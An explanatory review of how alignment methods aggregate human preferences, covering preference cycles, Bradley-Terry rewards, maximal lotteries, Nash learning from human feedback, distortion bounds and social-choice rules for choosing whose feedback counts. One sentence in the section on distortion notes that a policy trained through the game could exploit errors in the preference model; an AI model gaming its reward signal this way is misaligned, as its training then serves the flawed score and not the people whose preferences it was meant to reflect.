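If three annotators rank three responses at random, their majority preferences form a cycle about 5.6% of the time. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with random rankings, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Real annotators agree far more than random rankings would. There can also still be a Condorcet winner if a cycle involves only weak responses.

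There is little direct evidence about cycles in people's preferences. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found cycles in human choices, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated data set of such cycles. Many preference data sets have only two responses per prompt, so they can't contain a cycle.

Researchers have measured cycles more often in language models used as judges. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three such judges on answers to questions that need a long explanation. GPT-4o's choices formed a cycle in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 Scout's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 15.3%. Random choices would form a cycle in 25% of cases. Some of the judges' cycles may occur because the order of the answers affects their choices, since swapping the answers lowered the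 accuracy of Llama and Gemini by about two points but barely affected GPT-4o.

These are older models, and stronger judges may do better. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, GPT-4o produced fewer cycles than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. But asking a judge to reason before comparing two responses produced more cycles, even though it improved accuracy.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts some cycles in individual answers from noise alone, so finding cycles doesn't refute it. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) tries to distinguish noise from a failure of the model by increasing the number of items. If neighbouring items' rewards differ by a fixed amount, the model predicts that the share of cyclic triples will fall towards zero as items are added, but the share stayed roughly constant for three AI judges ranking homelessness assessments. However, this prediction depends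 on the range of rewards widening with each added item. If new items came from the same range as the old ones, Bradley-Terry would also predict a constant share.

A single model can produce cycles in the same way the 20 annotators do. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model's choices may mix several orderings, each of which is consistent.

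### Maximal lotteries

A voting rule that has to name one winner must overrule a majority somewhere in a cycle. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. Let M(y, y′) be the share of people who prefer y to y′ minus the share who prefer y′ to y. A distribution p is a maximal lottery if, for every distribution q,

E[M(y, y′)] ≥ 0, where y comes from p and y′ from q.

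Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. In the example, A beats B by a margin of 0.1, B beats C by 0.2 and C beats A by 0.3. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A, B and C get 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The lottery's average margin against an opponent that always writes A is zero, because it loses by 0.1 half the time and wins by 0.3 a sixth of the time. The averages against B and C are also zero.

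In this example, the Borda scores are 0.45 for A and 0.525 for both B and C, so the Borda rule needs a tie-break between B and C, even though 60% of annotators prefer B to C.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the other responses' chances, but Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy can, however close it is. For a fixed list of responses, linear programming can find the lottery quickly, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). The same paper shows that the lottery can shift sharply with the mix of people in the population, and proposes a version that guards against the worst plausible mix.

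Under this rule, gaining votes can also lower a response's probability, which never happens under the Borda rule. For example, if A's margin over B rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and nothing else changes, A's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.29.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues applied the idea to whole policies in 2023. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. As *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains, developers fit this model to comparisons by maximum likelihood. They then look for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

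max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve by changing its own policy alone. For one prompt with a fixed list of responses, it is the maximal lottery.

In practice both players also pay a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The best reply to a fixed opponent then has the same form as the best policy in RLHF, with a win rate in place of the reward. At the equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, so

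π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) e^(P(y ≻ π*)/β).

A Borda score is also a win rate, but against the comparison pool. Here the opponent is the trained policy, so if the preference model is accurate, the result doesn't depend on how often each pair appeared in the data. The penalty pulls the lottery towards the reference policy. In the example, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that writes all three responses equally often, the equilibrium probabilities are about 0.26 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.33 for C. With only two responses, the formula gives the same policy as IPO.

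A computer can't list every possible response, so developers approach the equilibrium by self-play. The policy writes one response, an opponent writes another, and the preference model estimates which one people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then makes responses that beat the opponent more likely. If the opponent were the latest policy, training could go round the cycle, with a policy that mostly wrote C learning to write B, then A, then C again. Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, damps this cycling by using an opponent partway between the current policy and the reference policy.

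Later methods still treat training as a game between policies, but change the number of players or the order in which they move. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which adapts the game-based approach to image generators, describes Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization as a game with more than two players. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, one policy commits to a response and a second sees it before replying. The second policy doesn't need to randomise, because every response in a cycle of preferences has another that beats it.

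When preferences contain no cycles, Nash learning may have no advantage over RLHF. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that the two produce the same policy when the payoff for a pair is one response's score minus the other's. If the payoff is the log odds of a win, this condition is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model.

### Scoring pairs without reading every pair

A preference model that reads both responses together has to process each pair separately, which means 36 passes for nine responses. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) instead gives each response a vector and computes the preference from the two vectors, so nine responses need nine passes. With two entries per vector, a suitable formula for the log odds that response v beats response w is

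v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the result, as it should. If every vector has the form (r, 1), the formula reduces to the difference in rewards, so Bradley-Terry is a special case. If the vectors for A, B and C have length 1 and point in directions 120 degrees apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability σ(0.87) ≈ 0.70.

To test whether their model could learn cyclic preferences, the researchers built cycles from UltraFeedback, where each response has separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They used more than one quality within each cycle. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness and C beat A on honesty. This produced four data sets of 216 to 363 examples. A model that gives each response a single score must get at least one pair in each cycle wrong. But because the cycles were built on purpose,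 the test doesn't show how often a developer would need a model that can learn them.

### Do the alternatives train better policies?

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (September 2026) compared two ways of choosing from 128 responses to the same prompt. Taking the response with the highest Bradley-Terry reward scored 64.0%, while solving the game between the responses scored 68.0%. The two methods used different trained models to judge the responses, so a better judge may explain part of the four-point difference. The game also needs a preference for each of the 8,128 pairs of responses, while the Bradley-Terry method needs only 128 rewards.

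In a separate test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning with Nash-MD gave a win rate of 41.5%, counting ties as half a win. Solving the game among 64 responses from the model before fine-tuning gave 50.5%. The fine-tuning lasted only one pass through the data, so longer training might close the gap.

The original Nash learning experiment compares training methods more directly. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports that a Nash-MD policy beat an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time on summaries.

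Small differences of this kind depend heavily on the judge. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) trains a policy to allow for errors in the preference model and compares it with Nash-MD on 1,000 prompts. With a small allowance for error, one policy won 49.6% of comparisons when DeepSeek-R1 was the judge and 76.4% when Nemotron-3 was. With a larger allowance, it won 57% to 59% with all three judges. These tests compare two kinds of Nash learning, so they provide no evidence about Bradley-Terry.

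In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) study judges that mark each response against a checklist written for the prompt. On 100 prompts, their judge often produced cycles when it had enough responses to compare. Judging each checklist item separately made cycles less common but didn't eliminate them. Their method, PROSPER, trains the policy on the checklist item where it currently does worst, against the strongest opponent near the reference policy. A formula gives that opponent, so PROSPER doesn't need to train a second network.

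They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in several ways:

| Training | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 25.3 |
| Weighted total of checklist scores | 42.5 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER with one overall judgment | 44.2 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER with the reference policy as opponent | 47.6 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 37.6 |

PROSPER clearly beat the weighted-total baseline, but that baseline also differed in that it scored each response on its own instead of comparing two. Comparing PROSPER with its fixed-opponent version better shows how much the game contributes. Replacing the fixed opponent, the reference policy, with the strongest nearby opponent added 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and 4.0 on AlpacaEval 2. None of the baselines was a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same judgments.

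### How much average benefit can a rule lose?

Cycles are one reason to replace the single score, and another is that pooled comparisons don't show how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average utility they could have had.

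In the choice model described earlier, a person prefers y1 to y2 with probability σ(η(u(y1) − u(y2))), where utilities lie between 0 and 1. At η = 5, a person picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

Suppose η = 5, and 20% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response. The remaining 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other response. People's choices between any two responses then split almost exactly evenly, because the minority's strong preference for A balances the majority's weak preference against it. A's average utility is 0.20 and every other response's is 0.08, but a rule that uses only one comparison from each person can't tell which response is A. If there are many responses, the rule will usually pick one other than A, which lowers average utility by a factor of 2.5.

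Nash learning never does worse than this kind of example makes unavoidable. The proof relies on the fact that the equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons with any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1, a straight-line bound on the sigmoid gives

σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η.

Let u be the utility of a response from the Nash policy and v that of a response from the best policy. Averaged over people and responses, the left side is at least zero, so the best average is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's average. This ratio equals

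(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

or (1/2 + o(1))η, where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as η grows. It is about 1.08 at η = 1 and 2.53 at η = 5. The Borda rule, which RLHF follows without a KL penalty, compares each response with the pool instead of with the best policy, so its proof has to use the bound twice. This squares the guarantee, to 6.4 at η = 5, which explains the η² limit mentioned earlier.

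A limit on KL divergence can make RLHF much worse but leaves the Nash guarantee unchanged. Suppose η = 10 and three responses have these utilities:

| Response | 4,999 people in 5,000 | One person in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

If C appears in the comparison pool 100,000 times as often as A or B, the rewards of A and B depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. Both nearly always lose, but B wins slightly more often because of the one person who loves it, so it gets a slightly higher reward. If the reference policy almost never produces C, a policy that must stay close to it can only produce A or B. RLHF picks B, whose average utility is 1/500 of A's. In such constructions, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with η. If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed η.

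With a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, the Nash guarantee applies to policies no further from the reference policy than the trained one. This guarantee is weak if the penalty is so strong that all of these policies are poor.

The exponential loss in the example comes from an extreme mismatch between the comparison pool and the reference policy, as Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. When RLHF caps the size of rewards, its distortion in a representative case is roughly proportional to η times B, where B limits how far the log-probability of a response can differ between the pool and the reference policy. If the two match, the distortion is at most a constant multiple of η, the same rate as Nash learning. Developers can therefore avoid most of the risk by collecting comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train.

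These guarantees also assume that the method knows the true win rates for one prompt. A real preference model has to estimate them from sparse data, as a reward model does, and a policy trained through the game could exploit the preference model's errors.

### Keeping disagreement visible

A method can do well on average and still ignore nearly half the population. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two responses where barely more than half of people prefer y1. Without a KL penalty, models trained with RLHF or Nash learning always produce y1, and a few changed votes would switch them to always producing y2. The penalty makes this change gradual, but the models still favour the majority's choice by more than its share of the votes. With β = 0.1, an even reference policy and a 60% majority for y1, the model produces y1 98% of the time under RLHF and 73% under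 Nash learning.

The simplest proportional rule is to pick a person at random and follow their first choice. In the example with 20 annotators, this produces A 35% of the time, B 25% and C 40%. C is the most common first choice, although the maximal lottery chooses it least often. However, pairwise shares don't determine how many people rank each response first. If 3 annotators ranked the responses ABC from best to worst, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 4 ACB, every majority would be the same size as before, but B would be the most common first choice.

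Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-place shares are consistent with the comparisons. In the example, at most 35% of people can rank A first, because only 35% prefer it to C. Their method builds a policy that stays close to the possible shares. It also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. An adjustable setting moves the policy towards the Condorcet winner when one exists.

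Other methods keep a separate reward for each group. Max-min RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the policy to maximise the average reward of the group that does worst. If one group gets a reward of 1 from y1 and 0 from y2, and another gets the reverse, the best policy produces each response half the time. Group size makes no difference, so 1% of the population would have as much influence as the other 99%. The method also needs rewards that are comparable between groups, but preference data leave an additive constant undetermined in each group's rewards, and changing that constant can change which group appears worst off.

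Developers often don't know which group each annotator belongs to, and Halpern and colleagues describe a method that works without this information. It fits a small set of reward models and weights so that the weighted share of models scoring a response higher matches the share of annotators who preferred it. Four reward models with weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2 could reproduce the cycle in the 20 annotators' preferences, even though no single model contains a cycle. A developer could then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random for each conversation. A more detailed version learns a reward for each user from a handful of their choices, though it could reinforce what people already believe.

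Asking each person more than one question can reveal information that is lost when comparisons are pooled. If y1 and y2 each win half the time, either everyone is indifferent or two equal groups have strong opposite preferences. When each person answers the same question twice, with independent noise, indifferent people repeat their first answer about half the time, while people with strong preferences nearly always repeat it. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole mix of preferences in models where rewards are linear in known features. A developer could then optimise for something other than the average reward, for example by favouring a response worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Response times can also indicate how strong a preference is.

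### The case for one score

For many prompts, nearly everyone prefers the same response, so these alternatives are unnecessary: a single reward, a maximal lottery and a proportional policy give almost the same result. A single reward also takes less compute than a table of pairwise preferences, works with standard reinforcement learning, and lets a developer see immediately which responses score highly.

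Some apparent disagreement is just error. Liu and colleagues treated cycles in their data as inconsistencies to find and correct before training a single Bradley-Terry reward. Combining human and AI labelling raised agreement from 81% with human annotation alone to 93% on objective questions, and from 76% to 84% on subjective ones. However, when a label in a cycle contradicted a trusted reward model, they corrected it or gave it less weight. That model gives each response a single score, so this check would also remove cycles that reflect real differences of opinion.

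Randomising can be worse than either option when the disagreement is about safety. If a policy refuses a dangerous request 80% of the time to reflect divided opinion, someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one answer.

Few developers have settled on an alternative to one score for everyone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that max-min training, Nash learning and maximal lotteries make the voting rule more explicit, but that some of this work is still preprint research, not settled practice.

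### Who should count, and by which rule?

In a 2024 position paper, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to decide who gives feedback and how to combine it. Developers who train on pooled comparisons make both choices by default. According to the economics survey, if the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the policy reflects that group's preferences and an unstated rule for combining them, not the preferences of society. Changing only the rule would leave the sample of contractors unrepresentative.

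In a 2025 summary of *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, its co-author Evi Micha argues that maximum likelihood assumes there is a true answer that people perceive imperfectly. When people disagree because they have different values, there is no true ranking to estimate. Micha would instead choose a rule by the requirements it satisfies, such as respecting unanimous preferences. But someone must still decide which requirements matter, because no rule satisfies them all. For example, a maximal lottery respects majorities but can penalise a response for gaining votes. The Borda rule avoids this problem by rewarding extra votes, but it can overrule a majority.

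Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose choosing a rule by its consistency. They randomly split the voters into two halves, apply every candidate rule to each half, and keep the rule whose two rankings agree most. This makes the result depend less on which annotators a developer happened to hire, but it can still be unfair, since a rule could ignore the same minority in both halves. A rule that always returned the same ranking would be perfectly consistent, so the researchers only consider rules that treat all items and all voters alike.

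*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats maximising average benefit, discouraging misreporting and limiting the harm to any person or group as different ways of choosing from the same set of possible effects on people. These goals compete, and the mathematics can show how much of one must be given up to gain more of another, but people still have to decide which trade-offs are acceptable.

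Others object to combining preferences at all. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. On this view, an assistant's duty not to deceive a user shouldn't depend on whether annotators preferred the deceptive answer. But negotiators can also disagree, so they would still need a rule for deciding when they have agreed.
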